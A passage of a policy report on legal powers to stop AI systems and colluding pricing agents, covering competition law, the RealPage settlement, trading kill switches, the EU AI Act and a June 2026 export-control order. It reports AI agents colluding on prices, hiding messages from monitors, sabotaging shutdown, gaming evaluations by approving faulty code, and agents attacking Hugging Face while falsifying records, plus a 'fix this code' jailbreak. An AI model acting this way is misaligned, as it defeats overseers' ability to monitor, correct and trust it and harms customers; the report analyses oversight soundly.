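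| The vendor pooled the data secretly | A weak case against the retailers, and an uncertain one against the vendor | Little evidence that the retailers agreed to anything |
| The agents sent each other their pricing plans | A good but untested argument that each retailer answers for its agent | The same argument, if a court accepts that software can make an agreement |

If the agents reacted only to public prices, the authority cannot issue an order against anyone under the cartel rules, even though it knows which systems raised the price and which companies run them. EU courts can infer a concerted practice from a series of coincidences only if there is no other plausible explanation, and independent learning by the agents is a plausible explanation. American plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, a standard the Supreme Court set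 in Monsanto (1984).

Collusion is easier to attribute when the data are pooled, because people designed the pooling and others signed the contracts, even if nobody foresaw the price. An EU authority could order the vendor to stop combining the data and the retailers to stop using a service that does so. Lawrance and Linsner note that a platform's terms of use can themselves amount to an anti-competitive agreement. Since the AC-Treuhand judgment of 2015, companies that help a cartel have been liable alongside its members. The authority would rely on the contracts, the vendor's records of which data fed which agent, and evidence that the retailers knew their competitors were also customers. A US authority would use similar evidence to argue that each retailer had joined a common plan. Addleshaw Goddard notes that American courts have reached different conclusions about shared pricing software,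 so the outcome could depend on which court hears the case.

If the vendor hid the pooling, the retailers can argue that, like a travel agency that never opened its mailbox, they did not know about it. The vendor is then hard to hold liable for helping a cartel, even though it is the obvious culprit, because that liability requires that others formed a cartel, and the supposed members were unaware of it.

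An authority can end the retailers' ignorance by writing to them to explain what the vendor does with their data. A retailer in the EU that kept using the service without objecting would then resemble the agencies that the Lithuanian court held liable. In the US, continued use would be evidence of a common plan, though probably not enough alone. A letter might therefore end the pooling before any order does. It would achieve much less if the agents used only public prices, because a retailer may lawfully know that its software follows its competitors' prices.

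### Stopping agents before the culprit is known

A fine requires full legal attribution, because it punishes a particular company for something it did. A temporary stop requires only that somebody controls a part the agents cannot do without, and that an authority has a legal ground for giving that person an order. That person need not be the wrongdoer. Modal removed the agents from its customer's rented machine at Hugging Face's request, before either company knew whose agents they were.

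That was a voluntary act by a company on its own infrastructure. An authority that compelled a cloud provider to do the same would have to show some likelihood of a breach, and the provider or its customer could challenge the order. But the authority would not have to know which model the agents ran or who would pay for the damage. In the coffee-machine case with pooled data, the vendor is such a point of control and could switch the three retailers' agents to fixed prices while investigators worked out who had known what.

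However, if the vendor also serves 200 other shops and the authority cannot tell which agents used the pooled data, it may have to suspend all of them. If the authority does not know who operates the agents, it cannot tell whether the same operator is running copies elsewhere.

If an order only requires switching off "Model A", the vendor could release Model A.1. An order forbidding the vendor to set competitors' prices with any software that uses their confidential data would still apply after an update, a restart or a change of name, because it binds the company and describes the prohibited conduct.

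## Standing powers to stop an AI system: competition, financial and product law

Once an authority knows which company to address, it needs a legal power to give that company an order. The US government used one such power, export controls, against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Competition, financial and product law contain others. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with cartels, runaway trading programs and dangerous goods, so each power covers some colluding agents but not others.

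### Final orders and interim measures

Authorities usually respond to a cartel by ordering the companies to end it. Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, in the text consolidated by the European Union (2009), lets the European Commission order companies to end an infringement it has found. The Commission may also impose any remedy that is necessary and proportionate. It can impose a structural remedy, such as the sale of a business, only if no change in behaviour would be equally effective, or if any equally effective change would burden the company more.

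An order to switch off a pricing agent would fit this wording, but the agent's owner could reply that banning the use of rivals' data would solve the problem with less damage. Time is a bigger obstacle, because the Commission must first prove the infringement. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that several EU investigations into algorithmic pricing are under way, but none has yet produced an infringement decision.

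Article 8 allows the Commission to order interim measures before it finishes a case. It must make a preliminary finding of infringement, and the case must be urgent because competition faces serious and irreparable damage. The measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. National competition authorities in the EU can also order interim measures.

If rival shops' agents had exchanged pricing plans, the messages might well establish a prima facie infringement. Irreparable damage would be harder to show, because overcharged customers can sue for their money and the shops can start competing again once the cartel ends. Interim measures let the Commission act on weaker proof of a breach, but agents that react only to public prices usually don't commit one.

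The threshold is lower in Britain, where section 35 of the *Competition Act 1998* lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give whatever directions it considers appropriate if it must act urgently to prevent significant damage to particular people or to protect the public interest. Until the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* changed the test, the damage had to be "serious, irreparable". Overcharges caused by colluding agents could meet the new test more easily. But the CMA must already have opened an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must give the company written notice before issuing a direction.

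The CMA can also act without finding an agreement. In a market investigation, it examines whether something about a market harms competition, and it can then impose remedies on the companies in that market. The CMA says this may let it deal with coordination without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. This is one of the few existing powers that could be used against two pricing bots that learned to match each other's high prices. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. However, a British market investigation normally takes up to 18 months, so it is better suited to changing how a market works than to stopping agents while they are coordinating.

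The statute that created the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) forbids "unfair methods of competition", which can cover more than the agreements that the Sherman Act forbids. The FTC once issued an order against four makers of a petrol additive whose pricing practices had made it easier to avoid competing, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1984. The court required evidence of an agreement, or at least of an anti-competitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason for the practices. An order against software that learned to collude while its owner only wanted more profit might fail on the same grounds.

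### The order that kept AI assistants running

The Commission has ordered interim measures under Regulation 1/2003 only twice, first against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, as PPC Land reports, and then against Meta in June 2026. The second order concerned AI systems, but it required Meta to give them access rather than stop them. In October 2025, Meta had banned rival companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, which left Meta's own assistant as the only one available there.

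The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out the timetable. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February. In March, Meta let the rivals back in for a fee. The Commission considered this equivalent to the ban and sent further objections in April. On 9 June, about six months after the investigation opened and almost eight months after Meta introduced the ban, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Italy's competition authority imposed its own interim measures sooner, in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026).

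If Meta disobeys the order, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The measures can last up to three years while the case continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

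Six months is quick for competition law, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The Meta case was also easier than one about colluding agents would be, because Meta had published the policy and nobody needed to work out who was responsible or what the company was doing. Even so, the Commission had to send further objections after Meta changed its terms. A software vendor could change its pricing agents during an investigation just as easily.

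Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* says such orders are rare because the burden of proof is fairly high, and treats the Meta case as a sign that the Commission now cares more about speed in digital markets. The Commission's reasoning applies only partly to collusion, because it feared that one company would permanently win a young market before a final decision, whereas high prices in an established market can fall again.

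### RealPage: an algorithm that kept running

US competition authorities usually have to persuade a court to stop a company. In an urgent case, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and it can issue a longer injunction after hearing both sides. Many cases end instead in a consent decree, a settlement that the court turns into a binding order. The best example for AI agents is the case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords.

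RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Two of its products used these data to recommend rents to the same landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords unlawfully agreed to share the data and that the software aligned their prices. It also alleges that the software never recommended a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling, and that landlords who used the software met to discuss pricing strategies.

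The case resembles the coffee-machine example in which a vendor pools the retailers' data. The government could point to contracts, meetings and design choices made by people. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align prices, and they used a version of the saying "a rising tide lifts all ships."

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. The Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, and the department settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement lets the company keep selling its software but restricts the data the software can use, how the company trains its models and which features it can offer.

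RealPage's software may generally use only public data and the property owner's own data to recommend a rent. An exception covers new buildings, which may lack two years of rental history. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area, where the two owners don't compete for tenants.

The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. About 7% of American leases run longer than a year, so the settlement treats data as inactive after 16 months. Future models must not distinguish between places within the country, and three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. This makes it harder for a model to learn what landlords in one city charge. RealPage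 must retrain any model that doesn't meet these conditions.

Under the settlement, if a landlord lets the software go above its price ceiling, the software must also be able to go below its price floor by the same percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor for a flat is $1,800 a month and the ceiling is $2,200. Under the alleged design, the software could recommend $2,310 when demand was high but never less than $1,800 when demand was low. Now, if a landlord lets it go 5% above the ceiling, to $2,310, it must also be able to go 5% below the floor, to $1,710. The landlord chooses the percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

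A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. The monitor can interview staff and collect documents. The government can inspect the software's code and demand an explanation of how the company trains the software and how the software sets prices. If RealPage breaks the rules, the government can ask the court to hold it in contempt, and need only show that a violation is more likely than not. The order lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

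These terms took effect before the court approved them because RealPage had agreed to follow them in the meantime. The court approved them in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), more than three years after the first renters sued.

Several critics thought the settlement too weak. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called it a "sham" and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing (Common Dreams). The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Gail Slater, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called it "as good as any relief we would get" (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*). RealPage's lawyer presented the settlement as an endorsement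 of changes the company had already made or planned (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

The pricing simulations described earlier give Hepner's objection some support, and the settlement might not stop RealPage's software from learning to keep rents high using advertised rents alone. But Slater probably had a point about what a court would have ordered. When the Justice Department listed the remedies it could have sought at trial, it mentioned bans on sharing data, on features that align prices and on discussions between landlords, but not switching off the software.

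The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage bound only that company, so the claims against landlords, among others, proceeded separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled with the department in August 2025, according to Courthouse News. North Carolina's case against RealPage continued after the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in October 2026. The money compensates some renters who paid high rents during the years the software kept running.

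### State laws on shared pricing software

California and New York have since made such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers common pricing algorithms, defined as methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids pressuring another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices, even without a wider conspiracy.

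In the coffee-machine example, the three retailers' rented agents would probably count as a common pricing algorithm even if they read only public prices. That alone would not make them illegal, because a plaintiff would still have to establish an agreement or coercion, although AB 325 makes it easier to get a case past its first stage. An agent that a shop built for its own use and did not share would fall outside the definition, even if it learned to avoid undercutting its rivals.

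New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but goes further in that market. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can be treated as having agreed not to compete, so prosecutors do not have to prove an actual agreement, which they might otherwise struggle to do. The ban is not limited to software that uses confidential data.

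Both laws expand what counts as a violation, but a state that wants to stop the software must still ask a court for an injunction. The laws could help an authority show that it is likely to win, which matters when it asks for a temporary order. They do little about agents that different firms run separately.

### Why trading firms have to have an off-switch

Financial regulators already require something close to the kill switch that some legislators want for AI. Under Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The same rule would cover a language-model agent that decided by itself when to buy and sell, because the EU defines algorithmic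 trading by how limited human involvement is, not by the type of program.

The American rule applies earlier, before orders reach the exchange. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have systems that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits or appearing to be mistakes. The rule does not explicitly require a button that cancels all orders, but a broker that could not stop a faulty program would struggle to comply.

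On 1 August 2012, a software failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes and a loss of over $460 million, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. A technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers, and an old, unused function on the eighth began sending orders without stopping. At one point, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight could technically have stopped trading at any moment, but its staff did not know which part was causing the problem.

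EU Delegated Regulation 2017/584 requires trading venues to be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders, including when a supervisor initiates the suspension. A supervisor can therefore stop a firm's orders at the exchange without relying on the firm's staff. Supervisors can also suspend trading in a particular share or bond. In the United States, the SEC can do so for up to ten business days if the public interest and the protection of investors require it.

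Trading halts need even less information, because they stop everyone. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within the hour. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the most important stock-index future for five seconds, after which its price stabilised. Many shares kept falling on other exchanges, and a few briefly traded for a cent. American exchanges have since introduced coordinated pauses of at least five minutes for individual shares, alongside longer halts for the whole market.

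This power would apply to the earlier example of identical models that all sell the same share at once. Nobody has to show that the models colluded or find out who runs them, because the sudden fall in price is enough to trigger a halt. But collusion that causes no sudden price change does not trigger one. The trading bots that became timid and profited together would not have set off a halt, and their owners would have had no reason to use their own kill functions.

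Trading firms could accept off-switches partly because a runaway algorithm tends to lose its owner's money, as Knight's did. A shop whose agents keep prices high has no such reason to stop them. Cancelling orders is also comparatively harmless, because an unexecuted order is only an offer to trade, which the firm can make again later, although it may miss a good price or be left holding a risky position. By contrast, an agent stopped halfway through repairing a database may leave it unusable.

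The rules also depend on conditions that rarely exist elsewhere. A trading firm needs a licence or registration, so a supervisor knows whom to contact and can threaten the firm's business. Orders for most widely traded shares go through a limited number of venues, and each venue can refuse them. Every order carries a time stamp and can be traced to a firm and often to an algorithm. EU rules require high-frequency traders' clocks to be accurate to within 100 microseconds, so investigators can work out which order came first.

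A shop needs no licence to let an AI agent set its prices, and it can publish those prices on its own website. It doesn't trade through an exchange shared with its competitors, and nobody keeps a joint record of what their agents did. An authority that wanted to copy the financial model could start with large online marketplaces. They are the closest equivalent to a stock exchange because they know their sellers, record their price changes and could freeze their prices.

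The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a system may be left running even where these conditions exist. OpenAI resembled both a trading firm and an exchange, but its staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. Financial rules partly address this problem by setting automatic limits that stop some trading without relying on anyone's judgement. Such limits are harder to define for agents that write software or send messages, because there is no equivalent of a 10% fall in a share price.

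### Withdrawing a system or model in the EU

Product law lets an authority act against a dangerous product without proving that anybody intended harm. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products on sale are safe, can investigate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to believe the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, and other EU countries then do the same unless somebody objects.

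Under the Act's definitions, a withdrawal prevents further supply of a system, while a recall can also disable it for businesses that already use it. If an authority only withdrew a pricing agent, shops that had already installed it might be able to keep using it.

Article 79 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would clearly apply to agents that jointly manipulate hospital equipment, but probably not to agents that keep the price of coffee machines high, even though their customers lose money. Product law could therefore stop some of the most harmful forms of collusion, but it is poorly suited to stopping an ordinary price cartel.

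The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are the basis for most AI agents. It has been able to enforce the rules for their developers since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A systemic risk comes from the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers.

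The Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the Commission could in principle act quickly, but it would usually need to evaluate the model first. The Commission does not appear to have ordered the withdrawal of any model so far, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

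The power also applies only to models on the EU market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so Article 93 would probably not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Regulators have already used data-protection law to stop a major AI service at short notice. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after making several changes. The authority could act quickly because the law gives it an emergency power and it knew who ran the service. It would have no power over colluding agents that handle no personal data.

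### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has made companies destroy a model, which goes further than ordering them to stop using it. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had allegedly misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them.

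The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefits of data it obtained unlawfully. This applies well to a pricing model that a vendor trained on competitors' confidential data, and RealPage's duty to retrain its models has a similar purpose. It applies much less well to an agent that learned to collude by trial and error from public prices, since the vendor was entitled to use that data. Deleting that agent might also achieve little, because a replacement trained the same way could learn to collude again.

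Deletion orders also tend to come late. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. Its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The ban is among the closest things in American consumer law to a shutdown order against an AI system, but according to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020.

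The FTC can move faster by asking a federal court for an injunction, and courts have closed fraudulent businesses within days at its request. The agency would need evidence that the law is being broken or is about to be. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. The investigation could produce evidence for an order, but it does not by itself stop any system.

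### The powers compared

The fastest powers stop trading or a single firm's orders, while those that could reach a pricing agent generally take months or years.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU final order, Article 7 | Proven breach of competition law | Usually years | Companies found to have broken the law | No decision on algorithmic pricing yet |
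| EU interim measures, Article 8 | Breach at first sight; urgent risk of irreparable damage to competition | About six months in the Meta case | Named companies, for a limited time | Once, to restore access for AI assistants |
| UK interim measures, section 35 | Open investigation; urgent need to prevent significant damage or protect the public | Could be weeks, but only after notice | Whoever receives the direction | None known |
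| UK market investigation | A feature of the market harms competition | Normally up to 18 months, plus time for remedies | Companies across a market, even without an agreement | None known against AI agents |
| US antitrust injunction or consent decree | Likely or proven breach, or a settlement | Days for an emergency order; 15 months to settle with RealPage | Named companies | RealPage, which had to change its software |
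| California and New York pricing laws | Agreement or coercion; in New York, landlords' use of coordinating software | As fast as a court allows | Shared pricing software; only rented homes in New York | No shutdown known |
| Trading firm's kill function | The firm's decision or its internal limits | Seconds | The firm's unexecuted orders | Covers any trading algorithm |
| Trading halt | Sharp price movement or disorder | Seconds if automatic | Everyone trading the affected product on the venues covered | Regularly interrupts algorithmic trading |
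| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | An investigation, then up to 15 working days | One country first, then possibly the whole EU | None known |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Developer's breach of duty or a serious systemic risk | No fixed deadline | General-purpose models on the EU market | No withdrawal known |
| FTC deletion order | Unfair or deceptive practice | Often years | The company's data and the models made from them | Several, including Everalbum and Rite Aid |

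## Emergency powers: the June 2026 export-control order and the shutdown bills

National-security law can stop an AI system within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from two of its models, and the company soon switched both off worldwide. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed shutdown powers written specifically for AI.

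### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organisations. Fable had been public for only a few days when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

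Export-control law, which governs which goods and technology may leave the country, lets Commerce tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly sent these letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

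Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

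On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in the same position might also get a faster result by negotiating.

The shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones. While the controls were in force, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, the same order might leave the models running for Americans.

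### The evidence, and why this was not a case of collusion

The two sides disagree about most of what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

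Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor weaknesses. It said the government already knew about them and other public models could also find them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that the company also denied receiving technical details or a genuine request to cooperate. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release.

According to CEPA, researchers in the study behind the complaint took open-source code with known security flaws, planted more flaws in new code, and asked the models for a security review. Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and this ordinary request apparently got past the safeguards. Anthropic had privately shown the paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity because defenders need to find and repair flaws every day.

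The request may be riskier than it sounds, because a model that repairs a hidden flaw also shows where the flaw was, and an attacker could use that against anyone who has not installed the repair. But the same is true of any good repair tool, so the government needed evidence that Fable made attacks substantially easier than rival models did. The government had published no such evidence when Just Security wrote about the order.

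Commerce issued the order because it feared that people might misuse the models. Nobody alleged that instances of Fable or Mythos had colluded against anyone. The case shows that an authority can take a leading model offline quickly when one cooperative company controls every copy. It provides no evidence about detecting collusion or tracing it to particular agents.

Export controls would also be poorly suited to stopping colluding agents. They apply only to exports, including the release of controlled technology to a foreign person. If an American company's agents collude on American machines, there may be neither an export nor a release. An order against foreign users could leave the colluding agents running while cutting off the security researchers trying to stop them.

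### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. His view of the law depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Model weights are the easiest case, because they are clearly technology. But Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

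Commerce could instead try to control dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it adequately. Rozenshtein concluded that Commerce would have to show that the model's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

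Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

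The government's best reply is that a model's answers can give the technology away. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that the rule on releases to foreigners excludes object code, the version of software that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

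Rozenshtein published his assessment on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The letter makes his argument about dangerous answers harder to use, because Commerce restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. According to the Harvard Law Review, the regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which might have given Anthropic another defence. The order therefore looks legally weaker than it did when Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, although Anthropic never challenged it in court.

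The constitutional objection is that Fable and its answers may be information protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Even if the government may restrict some of that information for security reasons, an order that covers poems and tax questions as well as attack code would be hard to defend as narrowly drawn.

Critics also suspected favouritism. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", and it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process for using such a power.

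### Who could sue, and who paid

A company that wants to overturn a federal agency's decision usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from that kind of review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but has a harder time arguing that the evidence was weak, which was one of the main complaints in the Anthropic case.

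On 23 June, a customer challenged the order in federal court in Washington. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, argued that giving someone access to a model over the internet does not release the technology, and that the models are informational materials. According to HSF Kramer, Legion claimed that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business. Commerce lifted the order a week later, before the lawsuit could have much effect.

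Legion's losses are the most specific reported, but many others also depended on the models. CEPA says the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems, while attackers could still turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. It also angered European allies. Researchers at the University of Surrey now advise Britain to prepare for a "foreign kill switch" by running advanced AI locally, listing loss of access in national risk registers, and negotiating guarantees between governments.

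### Older emergency powers

Other American laws, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), might be stretched to cover an AI shutdown. IEEPA lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts informational materials, and the Harvard Law Review describes it as an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order than export-control law. The Act would apply to colluding agents only if a foreign person or foreign property were involved.

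Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is more drastic. It lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A government could argue that these facilities include a data centre's network links, and cutting those links would limit the damage agents could do outside it. But the law deals with communications, not computing, and using it against rogue agents would require proclaiming at least a threat of war. Both laws leave a lot to presidential judgement, which is one reason to write a narrower power.

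### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to restrict or shut down powerful AI systems. The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The order would be the last of several steps:

1. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
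2. Covered companies must be able to stop the system from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.
3. The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
4. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, which can range from suspending one account to shutting the system down.
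5. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and activity records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks this, on site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning exercises in which a company deliberately looks for weaknesses in its systems. In the first, an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, conduct that its developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

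The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures when there is evidence of a credible risk but no incident yet, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures would be part of the general rules for companies. The bill allows emergency orders only after an incident, although hiding something from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

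A company could face fines of up to $20 million for each day it defies an emergency order, and up to $2 million for each day it breaches the bill's other requirements. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the fines for 25 days of defiance could equal a year's revenue from the system. A much larger company might be able to afford the fines, but the Attorney General could also ask a federal court to order it to comply.

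### Whether collusion would trigger an order

The bill does not mention collusion. If two shops' pricing agents learn to match each other's high prices, they are pursuing the profit their owners asked for, so this is probably not a loss of control. The owners may not have intended the agents to coordinate, but the damage would also have to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. In the earlier example of three retailers, each customer overpays by $15 for a coffee machine, so reaching that threshold would take about 6.7 million sales. The bill also does not say whether overcharges count as economic damage. Many pricing agents would fall outside the bill anyway, because smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter one that colluded in the certification experiment, cost far less than $100 million to develop.

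Secrecy would make an order much easier to justify. Suppose the agents of two rival shops hide their pricing plans in innocent-looking messages so that a monitoring program misses them. The agents would have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, so the Secretary could act even if customers had lost very little. If the same agents exchanged their plans openly, this trigger would not apply, although the harm to customers would be the same.

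The bill requires companies to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of any "violation of law", which would include price fixing. But the Secretary can use the emergency power only when there is a covered incident. A developer would therefore have to maintain a tool that could stop an ordinary cartel's agents, even though the Secretary might have no power to order its use.

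Agents that jointly escape their instructions fit the bill's trigger much better. If one agent writes faulty software and another approves it so that both score well, they may be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the trigger could cover even a trivial departure from instructions, so the proportionality requirement would have to prevent a full shutdown over a small mistake.

### Whether it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face

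The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack looks like a loss of control because the agents pursued an unauthorised goal and some falsified records, but it began during a structured test called ExploitGym. Anadolu Agency describes the attack as a warning about what AI systems could do, not necessarily an incident that would have activated the law.

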